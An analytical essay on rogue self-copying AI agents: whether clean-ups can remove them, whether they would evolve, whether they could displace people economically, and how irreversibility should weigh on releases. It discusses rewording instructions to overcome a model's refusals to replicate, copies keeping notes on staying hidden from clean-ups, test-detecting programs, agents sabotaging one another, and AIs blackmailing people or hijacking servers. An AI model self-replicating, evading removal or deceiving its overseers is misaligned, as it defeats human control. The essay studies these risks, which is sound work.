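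Most critics disputed the claim that AI could take over the entire internet. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University explains that the internet joins many separate networks, with equipment from different manufacturers running different software, and was built to survive the loss of any part. "That diversity is a defense," he says, and there is no central switch for an attacker to flip. This is a strong argument against a total takeover, but it doesn't make copies easier to remove. Defenders have no central switch either, and a copy in one part of the internet is safe from most of what happens in the others.

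Another reply is that AI copies depend on more resources than ordinary malware does. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that a traditional botnet costs almost nothing to maintain, whereas an AI swarm needs models and compute. Companies can monitor and cut off commercial models, and attackers who use open ones must pay for processors. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The Toronto worm was designed to run on stolen processors, which is one way around these constraints. But the supply of such processors is limited, and John Thickstun of Cornell University told CBS News that agents would need human help to gain much more computing power.

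Governments could make it harder for rogue copies to get compute by requiring sellers to check who their customers are. Some companies rent out powerful machines with hardly any checks, and shops sell graphics cards that can run a mid-sized model. Even if most countries adopted strict rules, copies could still run in countries with lax ones. Strict rules could plausibly limit rogue copies to a very small share of the world's processors, but they are unlikely to eliminate them.

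A larger population of copies also leaves more traces, so staying small and quiet would help it last. These replies give good reasons to expect that people could limit the growth of rogue copies, but much weaker reasons to expect that they could remove the last ones, which is what Anthropic's phrase "here to stay" is about.

Even a small population of copies could do harm. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that a persistent swarm could do billions of dollars of damage today by breaking into a few widely used software suppliers. Moshe Vardi of Rice University similarly told CBS News that an attack could be a disaster without covering the whole internet. The damage could remain after the copies that caused it were gone.

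Escaped copies may matter less each year. Leike expected an escaped model to lose influence as better ones appeared, and defenders with newer models should get better at finding old copies. Some copies would still remain, as Conficker did on a million machines. But an agent could avoid this decline by replacing its own model with a newer open-weight one whenever a suitable release came out. It would keep its instructions and memories and get upgrades it didn't have to develop.

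## Would the copies evolve, and in what direction?

Copies that nobody can fully remove would be a bigger problem if each clean-up left a hardier population behind. Natural selection could have that effect only under the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must vary, their offspring must inherit the differences, and the differences must affect how many offspring they leave. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* applies much the same test to computers. It concludes that they can't evolve to become humans' successors unless they learn to replicate without human help and keep getting better at it.

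Exact file copies inherit everything but, as Hintze pointed out, don't vary. Errors in transferring a weight file are rare, and a routine check of the file catches most of them. A million identical agents might do great damage, but they wouldn't evolve. Some would last longer by luck, for example by landing on a forgotten server, but their descendants on other machines would be no better hidden.

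Variation has to come from the parts of an agent that change between one copy and the next.

| Part of the agent | How it could change | What later copies inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, copied as a file | Hardly ever | The same weights |
| Instructions and notes | The agent rewrites them as it works | The latest version, if the agent passes it on |
| Tools and code | The agent writes or repairs scripts | The new scripts |
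| Weights, after fine-tuning (further training) or merging with another model | The agent needs enough compute to do this | The altered weights |
| The choice of model | The agent installs a different one | The new model |

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) includes nearly all of these in its checklist for deciding whether a system could start to evolve. The paper mentions Continual Harness, an existing system in which an agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory during one long run.

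Refusals are one example of how such differences could affect reproduction. In Palisade's tests, Qwen often refused to make the next copy, and rewording the instruction could overcome this. Suppose copies sometimes reworded the instruction as they passed it on, and one wording led to refusals 78% of the time and another only 10%. Other things being equal, copies with the second wording would leave about four times as many descendants per generation. If they started as one copy in a thousand, they would be the majority within five generations. The population would become less inclined to refuse, even if no copy wanted to survive. Nobody has run this experiment, and the 10% rate is invented, but current agents already have every ability the example requires.

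### Notes passed from parent to copy

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), an October study from Anthropic, provides the best evidence so far that copies can inherit improvements. Digital Trends reports that instances of the small model Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by earlier instances. By the fifth generation, their success rate had risen from 45% to 84%. A parent could pass on prompts and code in the same way.

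The article compares this to the ideas of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who thought animals passed on traits they had acquired during their lives. Animals mostly don't, but an agent that works out how to install a difficult piece of software can write the method down for its successor. Useful changes can therefore appear much faster than through random mutation. If the notes helped with the step limiting replication, a rise from 45% to 84% would multiply R by almost 1.9, enough to turn a shrinking population (R = 0.6) into a growing one (R = 1.1).

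This is inheritance of learned traits, which is different from selection. An equation published by the geneticist George Price in 1970 separates the two. Let z be a trait, such as an agent's success rate, w the number of copies the agent makes, and Δz the difference between a copy and its parent. The average change in the trait over one generation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

where a bar means an average, Cov is the covariance and E is the expected value. The term with the covariance measures selection, and is positive if agents with a higher success rate make more copies. The other term measures how much copies differ from their parents, which includes everything they learn from notes. If every instance has exactly one successor, w never varies and the selection term is zero, yet the success rate can still climb from 45% to 84%.

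To demonstrate selection, researchers would have to let lines of copies with different notes compete for the same machines and count each line's descendants. This could show selection for self-preservation only if some of the notes affected how copies responded to removal. A note about which software to install first, for example, helps a copy work but gives it no reason to avoid deletion.

Notes can also spread between agents that are not parent and copy, much as bacteria swap genes. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents picked up goals from one another's messages. A harmful goal could spread through a population this way faster than the agents carrying it could reproduce.

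### Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution could make the most influential future AI agents selfish. He reasons that natural selection produces altruism only in limited situations, and that AI development isn't one of them. He also thinks selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures and lets market success determine which designs survive. The two effects would reinforce each other, since selfish systems are more likely to take control from the people who might restrain them. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this.

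*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" broadly, for any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless counts as selfish even if it has no concept of humans. So does one that helps engineers build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand. Companies clearly buy systems with such traits, so the argument is plausible on this definition. But the argument gives little reason to expect a drive for self-preservation, because a company loses nothing if its software is easy to delete.

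The argument fits rogue copies better, since no customer is choosing among them. *We might be dropping the ball* uses it to predict that surviving copies will become better at preserving themselves. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made a related case in an April 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes as AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Maarten Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes the paper's comparison of containment to antibiotics. Unless a measure is completely effective, it selects for whatever can get around it.

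Suppose ten copies out of 1,000 carry a note on how to stay hidden. A clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, leaving about ten ordinary copies and five hidden ones. The hidden type has gone from 1% of the population to a third. If both types grow back at the same rate, a second clean-up raises its share to 96%. This takes only two rounds because the note already existed, so the clean-ups only had to change how common it was. But a copy that works slowly to avoid attention probably makes fewer copies, so the ordinary type would regain some of its share between clean-ups. And if one measure disabled every copy at once, there would be no survivors to select.

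### What selection did to simple programs

The ecologist Thomas Ray watched selection act on self-copying programs in Tierra, a system he built around 1990. The programs competed for computer memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first one by hand, using 80 instructions. Tierra added random errors and, when memory filled up, deleted mainly old and faulty programs, without anyone choosing which ones survived.

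Parasites soon evolved. One was only 45 instructions long and had no copying code of its own, so it ran a neighbour's. Some hosts then became resistant, and other programs evolved that captured the parasites' processor time.

The scaffold-only copies in the Toronto worm experiment worked in a similar way, sending queries to the few machines that held the weights. The researchers designed them that way, but selection might well favour the same arrangement, because a copy without weights is quicker to make and can run almost anywhere. If too many copies relied on too few models, though, each would wait longer for answers, and copies with their own weights would regain the advantage.

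Avida, a similar system from the 1990s, produced a result more relevant to safety testing. Charles Ofria, one of its creators, wanted to keep out mutations that made programs copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to detect the test from its inputs and stop copying there, then copied quickly once back in the main population. When Ofria made the inputs look the same in both places, programs evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time, at random, so some passed the test.

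These programs were far too simple to understand that anyone was testing them. The ones that behaved differently under test simply survived Ofria's deletions. But Tierra and Avida had constant random mutation and a great many generations, and rogue AI copies might have neither.

### Is AI development more like breeding?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that evolution becomes less like natural selection in the wild as intelligent agents take more control of it. AI companies choose which models to build on, much as farmers choose which animals to breed, so they can select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies doesn't change this, because customers want helpful products. According to the abstract reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), they do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs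 could pose a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

Much of the later dispute is about how far current AI development resembles breeding. Müller and his co-authors point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the system archives the results. Boudry seems right to answer that, in this case, people chose the two programming benchmarks that largely decide which agents have offspring.

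Boudry has a weaker answer to the objection that farmers breed animals for traits like milk yield, whereas companies breed AI for intelligence, which could make it harder to control. He replies that chess programs have become far better at chess than any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, whereas an agent with a command line can act on the systems that are supposed to restrain it.

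Open-weight models have no single breeder. Müller and his co-authors think that their development therefore looks more like ecology, and that criminals may select for attacking ability. Boudry compares the situation to dog breeding, where thousands of owners with different tastes produced many kinds of dog. He argues that a criminal who picks the most evasive agents is also breeding them, so any harm comes from human intentions. That is a fair point against Hendrycks, but it doesn't make rogue copies much less worrying. Someone who deliberately bred agents to evade removal could succeed in far fewer generations than blind selection would need, and could then release them.

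Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and could miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Ofria's experience with Avida suggests that this answer is too relaxed. He also judged programs by their behaviour, and his test selected ones that passed it without having the property he wanted. However, he controlled only which programs died, while AI companies also control which models they develop further. People trying to clean up rogue copies would control only which copies died, much as Ofria did.

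Both sides agree that nobody has yet observed natural selection among self-copying AI agents. Müller and colleagues write that the self-copying demonstrated so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but thinks some will probably escape eventually.

He also expects selection to work in more than one direction. Viruses often become less lethal over time, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A copy that used little of a machine's power and did no damage might likewise outlast one that drew attention. One commenter on Boudry's essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, so escaped AI might keep much of what its breeders selected for. The refusal example suggests that any such trait would last only if it didn't interfere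 with copying.

### Slow generations and small populations

Boudry doubts that AI will develop selfish drives, mainly because this would take so many generations. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he writes of thousands of generations of blind selection, and in *What Does AI Want?* of millions of rounds. The difference matters a great deal for agents that copy themselves quickly. The table uses the copying times given earlier and assumes that every attempt succeeds, so real generations would take longer.

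| Time per generation | 1,000 generations | 1,000,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (data-centre processor) | 6 weeks | 114 years |
| 28 hours (fastest estimate for TV boxes) | 3 years | 3,200 years |
| 150 hours (slowest estimate for TV boxes) | 17 years | 17,000 years |

Selection is also weaker in small populations, because chance matters more in them. If defenders hold a population steady at R = 1 and one copy acquires a change that raises its own R to 1.1, its line still has an 82% chance of dying out under the branching model. As a rough rule, selection outweighs chance only when the advantage is larger than one divided by the population size. With eight copies, one for each device in Anthropic's spreading test, the advantage would have to exceed about 12%.

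These objections count strongly against the idea that rogue copies would soon evolve new drives by blind selection, but less against the idea that they would get better at evading detection. An agent can try several methods, keep the one that works and write it down, all within one generation and without waiting for a lucky mutation. It also starts with whatever its model learned in training about how people detect intruders. A small, slow population could therefore become harder to remove, mainly through learning rather than selection.

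### Would an AI make successors that it couldn't trust?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives a different reason to expect less change. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable successor would threaten the AI that made it for the same reasons that advanced AI might threaten people. The successor could have different goals, and it would be better at pursuing them. (Salib writes of AIs "fearing" this, but says the argument needs only that they act as if they did.)

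Giving the successor the same training target wouldn't solve the problem, because systems often learn something other than what their trainers reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, and the AI learned to value collecting them. Later, when there were twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. In Salib's example, an AI trained to make paper clips learns to value bending metal. It trains a better successor on the same target, but the successor discovers casting and learns to value that instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but from the first AI's point of view it is a dangerous failure.

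Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and controlling its successor's goals. Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and controlling a successor's goals the hardest. If so, AIs would see the danger before they could improve themselves, and would wait, perhaps for a long time, until they could improve safely. If they learned to control a successor's goals before recognising the risk, they would have no reason to pause.

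Salib argues that making exact copies may not avoid the problem, even though a copy has the same goals as the original. First, large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended, as companies and governments do. Second, an AI's goal may refer to itself. If its goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, a copy with the same goal would compete with it for metal. Salib expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself.

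His second reply seems weak for today's agents, whose goals come largely from written instructions. If an agent's instruction is to keep a website running, a copy with the same instruction is a helper, and it doesn't matter which of them does the work. But in Anthropic's August experiment, conflicting instructions led instances of the same Claude model to sabotage one another. Identical weights therefore don't guarantee shared goals, though an agent that copies its instructions along with its weights avoids most of the problem. Salib's argument barely applies to exact copying, but applies much more strongly to fine-tuning or switching to a new model.

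Agents that followed Salib's reasoning would copy themselves faithfully and avoid risky changes, which would also leave selection much less variation to act on. But if even a few copies fine-tuned themselves or switched models without worrying about the result, and some of those changes helped them spread, their descendants would come to outnumber the careful ones. Small models, which run most easily on ordinary hardware, may also be the least likely to recognise the risk of such changes. Salib expects AIs to be better than people at cooperating to prevent this kind of race, but that would be hard for rogue copies, which would have to find and restrain one another while hiding from everyone else.

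## Could self-copying AI outcompete people and other intelligences?

Even if rogue copies lasted for decades, whether they displaced anyone would depend largely on how much they needed the same things as people and other AI systems.

### Who competes for what

| Competitor | What rogue copies would take from it | Overlap in needs |
|---|---|---|
| Other rogue copies | Hijacked machines, criminal income | Almost complete |
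| AI systems under human control | Processors, electricity, paying customers | Large |
| People | Jobs, money, energy, land, political influence | Small now, but larger if AI can do most paid work |
| Animals | Land and water | Very small, unless power plants and data centres spread over their habitats |

In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause tested competitive exclusion, the principle that two species can't stably share one niche. He kept two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in tubes and fed them the same bacteria. Each did well alone, but when he put them together, one drove out the other. The losing species survived alongside a third species that fed mainly at the bottom of the tube.

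A simplified version of the usual equations for competition makes the difference between a pest and a replacement clearer. Let K be the size a population would reach without competitors, N the number of competitors, and a the share of one individual's needs that each competitor takes. The population then settles at

K − aN

and disappears only if aN reaches K. If rogue copies took 2% of the resources that people depend on, people would have 2% less for as long as the copies lasted, but the copies would displace nobody. Rats have lived off human food stores on roughly these terms for thousands of years.

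In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Anthony Aguirre compares artificial general intelligence (AGI) released without controls to invasive species such as the cane toad and the zebra mussel. In parts of the Great Lakes, zebra mussels nearly wiped out the native mussels that eat the same food. For people living there, they are mainly an expensive nuisance that blocks water pipes. Aguirre expects AGI to be much worse than a nuisance because it could do what people do, including earning money, hiring staff and arguing its own case, and could also upgrade itself. He calls the replacement of humans as the dominant species "virtually inevitable" if AGI is widely released. The comparison is reasonable for AI that can do nearly everything people do, but it fits poorly with the small models that have copied themselves so far, which share a niche mostly with other malware.

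### How a growth advantage adds up

Suppose one population grows faster than another by a constant rate s. The ratio of their sizes, x/y, then changes over time t as

x(t)/y(t) = x(0)/y(0) × exp(st)

A population that starts at one millionth of the other's size draws level when exp(st) reaches a million, which takes 13.8/s.

| Monthly advantage | Time to draw level from a thousandth | Time to draw level from a millionth |
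|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58 years | 115 years |
| 5% | 11.5 years | 23 years |
| 20% | 35 months | 69 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 28 months |

Starting a thousand times larger only halves the time needed to catch up, so the size of the advantage matters much more than the size of the first outbreak. But the advantage has to last. The network of hijacked Android TV devices described earlier doubled about every three and a half months, a growth rate of 20% a month. At that pace, it would have needed nearly six years to catch up from a millionth of its rival's size, even if the rival wasn't growing at all, but Google dismantled it after about two years.

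AI systems under human control would probably be multiplying too. If the rogue population doubled every year while the controlled population tripled, there would be 32 times as many rogue copies after five years, but the ratio of rogue copies to controlled systems would have fallen by 87%. Rogue copies can therefore spread with any reproduction number above 1, but to outcompete a growing rival they must grow faster than it does.

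### Rogue copies that amass resources

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, that AI systems no more intelligent than people could defeat humanity through numbers, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes that the systems would cooperate against people, and leaves aside why they would want to defeat them.

His estimate starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He supposes that the first system able to do any job a person can do remotely takes 10³⁰ calculations to train, and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The training processors could then run one copy for

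10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. Equivalently, they could run 300 million copies for a year, which is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and work out how to run more copies on each processor, so Karnofsky thinks the population could soon reach billions.

These numbers apply to whoever owns the processors, and rogue copies would start with very few. Running 300 million copies at once would take about 3 × 10²² calculations a second, roughly three times what *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) estimates as the world's AI capacity in 2025. The imagined botnet of two million TV boxes would match about 40 H100 chips, each capable of around 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so it could support perhaps 400 of Karnofsky's workers.

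Karnofsky mostly expects companies to make the copies, because that would be profitable. The AIs would then need a "headquarters" where nobody could shut them down. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting property for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. He also considers a world where people deliberately keep advanced AI rare. Processors would then be plentiful and AI competitors few, so a single escaped system could multiply quickly. A rogue copy that started small could do the most in this scenario, but the scenario doesn't resemble 2026, when companies with far more money than it would have are already competing for good processors.

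The argument makes a good case that a huge, coordinated population of capable AIs could win a conflict with people, but it doesn't explain how a small rogue population would grow that large despite opposition. The evidence on coordination is also mixed. OpenAI's agents cooperated against Hugging Face, but Anthropic's agents sabotaged one another.

### Legal copying and falling wages

AI could also push people out of paid work without any copy escaping. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, makes an early version of this argument about "uploads", computer simulations of particular human brains. He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is deciding whether to let someone copy her. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living after repaying the loan for its hardware. Each copy adds a lawyer to the market and lowers wages, and she keeps agreeing until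 wages reach the lowest level she would accept. Only a few uploads need to reason this way for wages to fall that far. Many of the world's contract lawyers might end up being copies of one person.

With today's agents, a company makes this decision, and it will keep adding copies as long as each one earns more than it costs to run. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the idea into a standard growth model. Output is

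Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents say how strongly output depends on each input. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines that can replace them.

While machines that can do people's work are too expensive to build, ordinary computers make people more productive and wages rise. Once it pays to build these machines, they compete with people for the same work, and wages fall as fast as the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, wages drop to about 3% of their former level in ten years. Meanwhile, in Hanson's example, economic growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year.

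Rising wages would not prove that workers were safe. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) finds that automation can make wages fall steeply before machines can do every task. A government could try to hold wages up by law, but Hanson thinks this would put it at a disadvantage against other places and tempt businesses to run copies in secret, according to Gizmodo.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider what would happen if copies also had rights. A basic income shared equally between people and digital minds would soon fall below what a person needs, because digital minds could multiply quickly. If each copy had a vote, copies would become the majority and could change the laws on property. This could all happen legally, but only if legislators first gave copies rights that no AI system has today. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that societies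 would probably restrict reproduction or voting if people could duplicate themselves, so similar limits on digital minds might be fair.

### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a broader loss of human influence, which again requires neither escape nor an AI that seeks power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. If AI did the work, this pressure to look after people would weaken.

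Governments funded largely by oil depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government funded largely by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly, and it could also use AI to predict and suppress protests. Past dictators at least needed people to staff their police forces, and those people could refuse orders.

The usual remedies could make the problem worse. If people asked the state to share out AI profits, they would come to depend on the state just as it was starting to need them less. Companies that profited from replacing workers would also have more money to lobby and advertise against any limits. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a manager who insists on human decisions may lose business to one who doesn't.

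Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects disempowerment to ordinary use of AI assistants. If teams of people and AI produce work that fits human values less well but still outcompete people working alone, a growing share of important work will drift away from those values.

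*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such scenarios show people sliding towards disaster without a serious fight. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down, whereas new technologies have often provoked political movements and conflict. People also react to what they expect. Fear of losing control to AI could cause upheaval long before AI is able to take control, just as a rumour can bring down a healthy bank.

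Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they think the pressures on different institutions would reinforce one another and weaken it. Strikes, votes and consumer boycotts work best while companies and governments still need people, so alarm is more likely to change the outcome if it comes before AI does most of the work. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflict.

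Removing every rogue AI copy would do almost nothing to prevent falling wages or gradual disempowerment. Both depend on cheap copying, but authorised copying is enough, because a company that can copy a trained AI worker has little reason to train another person.

### Larger rivals

Rogue copies would compete with AI systems backed by much more money and computing power. Suppose the best models earn $10 for each hour on a processor, while a rogue copy running an older model earns $3. Competition pushes the rent towards what the best users can afford, and once the rent passes $3 an hour, the rogue copy can't pay it. The same pressure that drives down wages in Hanson's model would therefore drive rogue copies out of the market for processors. Companies and governments could also use their stronger models to find the copies that remained.

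An agent that steals computing power doesn't have to pay for it, and one that commits crimes has no lawful competitors in that work. These advantages might well sustain a small population, but criminals with better models would compete for the same few suitable machines. To keep growing faster than the companies' own systems for years, rogue copies would need an advantage that nobody has yet identified.

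Karnofsky answers that the larger systems might not take people's side. If they cooperated with each other and shared goals that conflicted with people's, having many companies and governments own them wouldn't help. This is a serious reply, but it implies that most of the danger would come from systems that people build and run themselves. Rogue copies might start such a conflict or join it, but they would contribute little of the computing power.

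### Gains from trade

Economists usually answer the fear that better workers will leave others with nothing to do by citing the principle of comparative advantage. Two sides can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on the work where its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that, in the most straightforward models, wages rise even when machines can do everything people can. Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, and people might likewise gain from trading with machines. The essay accepts that wages could also fall to zero.

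Trading with AI doesn't guarantee people a living. Suppose an AI-controlled robot costs $1 an hour to run and can write ten reports or pack ten crates an hour. Competition brings the price of writing a report or packing a crate down to 10 cents. A person who can write one report or pack five crates an hour earns the most by packing, at 50 cents an hour. That person gains from trade but may not be able to afford food. Horses could still pull carts after motor vehicles arrived, but the work no longer covered the cost of keeping them. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

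Food might get cheaper as well, of course. If all prices fell as fast as wages, nobody would be worse off. The danger comes from things that copies can't produce more of and might also want, such as land. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes this argument with a model in which output depends on labour, capital and a fixed amount of land. Suppose that labour accounts for 60% of income, capital for 30% and land for 10%. With no improvement in technology, the model gives these results:

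| What AI adds | Effect on wages |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times more labour, with the same capital | Fall by 94% |
| 1,000 times more labour and capital | Fall by 50% |
| 1,000,000 times more labour and capital | Fall by 75% |

Wages are most likely to crash suddenly if companies can add AI workers much faster than they can build factories and railways. If capital keeps up, wages fall slowly enough for better technology to make up for it, perhaps for a long time. Epoch AI's essay predicts that innovation will eventually run out, since growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹. The essay's guess is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence by 2045 and a two in three chance by 2125.

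In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages but agrees that workers would become marginal. In his model, AI eventually does at least part of every kind of work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy. Leaving any of these kinds of work entirely to people would hold the economy back, because the number of people stays roughly fixed while computing power grows. A worker then earns at most the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Average wages are higher than before AGI, but the share of total income that goes to wages falls towards zero. Restrepo's main model has no fixed supply of land, which probably explains much of the difference from Epoch AI's forecast.

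The fall in labour's share could take a while. It can't exceed

human computing power / (human computing power + machine computing power)

where human computing power is the amount needed to replace all workers. If replacing each of eight billion people takes 10¹⁵ calculations a second, at the low end of the range Restrepo uses for a brain, the total is 8 × 10²⁴. AI capacity would have to grow about 500-fold from its 2025 level before this limit fell to 60%, roughly labour's present share in the United States. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds that essential physical work could stay with people for much longer if robots need far more computing power for it than AI needs for office work.

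### Owning land and capital

People could live on income from what they own instead of wages. They own nearly all the world's land, buildings and companies, and an economy full of AI workers would make many of these more valuable. In Hanson's growth model, human incomes can rise quickly while wages collapse, if people keep a fixed share of capital. In 1994 he advised readers to prepare by investing in assets whose value doesn't depend on wages. This would do little for the many people who own almost nothing, unless governments taxed the gains and shared out the revenue.

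Owners could still lose ground to AI systems that save more. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems will effectively own themselves. Suppose such systems earn 40% a year on their capital and reinvest all of it, while people earn the same return but spend a quarter of what they earn. Human wealth then grows at 30% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, while the AI systems' wealth grows at 40%. Human wealth relative to theirs therefore halves every seven years and falls by a factor of about 22,000 in a century. Hanson told readers who didn't want to become much-copied uploads to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage".

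Ownership also lasts only as long as someone enforces it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have often seized property, and a state that no longer needed its citizens' work would have less to lose by doing so. Hanson thinks revolts by well-integrated groups are rare. For example, short people could attack tall people and take their property, but they have tall friends and know that another group might be next. For this reason, he recommends letting uploads live, work and trade among everyone else, and he thinks the same applies to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. This advice is sensible for uploads, which begin with human attachments, but an AI system might have none. Rogue copies, which hide from the law and run on stolen machines, are hardly integrated at all.

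### Would replacement be a loss?

If AI copies have no experiences and nothing can go well or badly for them, a world with only copies would be a terrible loss on almost any moral view. Nobody knows whether current systems have experiences. Shulman and Bostrom consider future digital minds that do have experiences, and that might get far more happiness than people from the same resources because they need fewer resources to keep running and could feel more intense pleasure.

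On a simple total utilitarian view, which counts only the sum of well-being, replacing people with such minds would be an improvement. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this view would require people to hand over everything and die out if they were no longer useful. Person-affecting views hold that morality is about benefiting those who exist rather than creating new lives. They give no reason to make such minds, and a strong reason not to if the minds would harm people alive today. Many rights-based views also forbid taking people's property or lives to increase total well-being. Some philosophers think it is acceptable for a species to favour its own members, though Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to defend racism and cruelty to animals.

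These views conflict much less if people and digital minds can both have plenty. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to people. A total utilitarian would find this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. People might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because an economy run by digital minds could be so much richer than today's that even 0.01% would be a fortune. The arrangement would have to last after people became a tiny minority, so Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold it. That might work for minds that people design, but nobody would have chosen the goals of rogue copies. Karnofsky warns that AIs which defeated humanity might place no value on beauty or preventing suffering, and in that case even a total utilitarian would have little reason to welcome them.

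## How should irreversibility affect decisions made before release?

On present evidence, the reproduction number of a rogue copy on a server could be anything from 0.001 to 72. Developers have to decide what to release long before anyone narrows that range. "Release" here means any step that could start a spread, such as publishing a model's weights or giving a self-copying agent access to the open internet. If people could undo a bad release, it would often make sense to release and watch what happens. If they couldn't, there is an extra reason to wait, which economists worked out in the 1970s in work on forests.

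### The value of waiting

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner might replace each uncertain quantity, such as how much people will value the forest in thirty years, with its average and then add up costs and benefits. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible choices too often, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made a similar argument about developing wild land. Planners can use what they later learn about a forest only if they haven't already felled it. Economists call the value of keeping this choice open *option value*, or more exactly *quasi-option value*. According to the OECD, it changes the ordinary cost-benefit rule only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance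 to learn more.

In an example with invented numbers, releasing an AI system brings a benefit of 10 if the system is safe, which has a probability of 0.95. If it is unsafe, the release causes a loss of 20 when people can undo it and 500 when they can't. Waiting a year causes a loss of 2 and reveals for certain whether the system is safe.

Release now, reversible: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5

Release now, irreversible: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.5

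Wait: 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5

Waiting is worth the same whether or not a release can be reversed, because nobody who waits releases a system that turns out to be unsafe, so the size of the loss it would cause doesn't matter. Even when the risk, the benefit and the downside of waiting are the same, it is better to release now if the release is reversible and to wait if it isn't.

An ordinary expected-value calculation would also have ruled out the irreversible release in this example, since −15.5 is worse than doing nothing. Option value makes more difference when the risk is lower. If p is the chance that the system is unsafe and L is the loss, releasing now is worth 10(1 − p) − pL and waiting is worth 10(1 − p) − 2, so waiting is better whenever pL is more than 2.

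| Chance that the system is unsafe | Release now, reversible | Release now, irreversible | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.49 | 7.99 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| 5% | 8.5 | −15.5 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 4 | −92 | 6 |

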